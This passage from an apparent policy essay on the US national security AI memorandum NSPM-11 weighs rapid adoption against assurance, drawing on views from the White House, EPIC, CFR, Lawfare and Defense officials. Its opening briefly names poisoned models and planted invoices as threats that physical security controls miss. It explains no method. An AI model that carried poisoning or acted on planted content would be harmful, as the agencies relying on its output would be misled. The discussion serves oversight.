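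The controls in the last column mostly cover people, buildings and cables. They keep unauthorized readers away from secrets fairly well, but do much less about a poisoned model or a planted invoice. The unpublished test methods therefore matter a great deal, because classified work has plenty of rules for protecting the information given to a model, but no common standard that the public can see for deciding whether to believe its output.

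Civilian agencies are also still working out how to govern AI security. In October, a council of federal security chiefs set up a group to develop ways of doing so, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*.

### Speed against assurance

The administration argues that delay is dangerous too. According to the White House, earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that kept good tools from soldiers and made agencies dependent on single suppliers, while competitors went ahead with little regard for human oversight. The *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 adds that AI can protect troops and make operations precise enough to spare civilians. On this view, an agency that waits for perfect safeguards risks failing to prevent a war and then losing it.

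Other officials have put it more bluntly. In a January memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe said his agency would take "smart risks" and correct its course as it went, because no approach is risk-free.

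A better argument for speed than these slogans is that people who can't get a good approved tool may use an unapproved one. CISA's acting director sought permission to use the public ChatGPT although his department had its own chatbot. NSPM-11 requires agencies to close the gap between what the public can use and what their staff can. The argument about single suppliers also has some merit, since the Pentagon needed months to move its classified work off Claude.

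Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives two views from the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Agencies can't build the best models themselves, so they have to use contracts, several competing suppliers and their own tests to control technology they don't own. He approves of this but writes that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". He also thinks Congress should write the main safeguards into law and set the limits on domestic surveillance, because the memorandum doesn't settle who decides what is lawful.

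Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who ran the automation-bias experiment with Lauren Kahn, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. Experts from both parties have long wanted named commanders to be responsible for how the military uses AI. He doubts whether people will trust this administration to apply its own rules, since it has spent much of its term resisting limits on executive power. He also asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a company like Anthropic.

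Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift between the two memorandums, from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Its disagreement with those who see continuity is partly about whether to compare the memorandums' principles or the procedures that came with them. Horowitz is right that the principles overlap a good deal, but the procedures changed much more, which is the basis of EPIC's criticism.

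The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum, NSPM-11, promises to respect civil liberties without telling agencies how. Biden's policy came with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which prohibited some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing the risks. The prohibited uses included taking people out of decisions about nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 has no comparable public list, although its classified annex may contain one.

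EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum can't override those protections, and it separately requires agencies to follow the Constitution. The wording still matters because an analyst deciding whose messages a model may search is more likely to read her agency's instructions than a court judgment.

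The administration's threat model includes foreign enemies and unreliable suppliers. EPIC adds the possibility that the government itself will use a working, well-protected model against people it has no right to watch. Air gaps and clearances don't help with that, because the people misusing the system would have authorized access. Addressing this misuse requires limits on use, records that an inspector can read, and someone with the authority to act on them.

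How quickly an agency can reasonably deploy AI depends largely on whether it can undo its mistakes. GenAI.mil could reasonably offer staff a chatbot for drafting training schedules before every test method was ready, because the agency can replace a bad model and staff can correct a bad schedule. The case for deploying early is much weaker when an agency wants to train a shared model on secret reports, let an agent delete captured files or use a model to suggest targets. The agency should finish testing before doing any of these, even if its staff have to wait a few months.

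NSPM-11 doesn't make that distinction clearly. It set the same 3 October deadline for faster buying procedures and baseline security practices, and ChatGPT Mil went live a month before that deadline. The Pentagon may privately apply stricter conditions to dangerous uses. Lawfare suggests that the department's emphasis on acceleration could make the assessment framework Congress ordered less focused on safety than the law's wording implies, though it finds the law and the department's priorities closer on cyber security.

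Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's four parts into contract requirements, and a company that fails to meet them could then lose business. Congress has another chance to add its own requirements in the fiscal 2027 defence act. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon and a framework for deploying new models rapidly.
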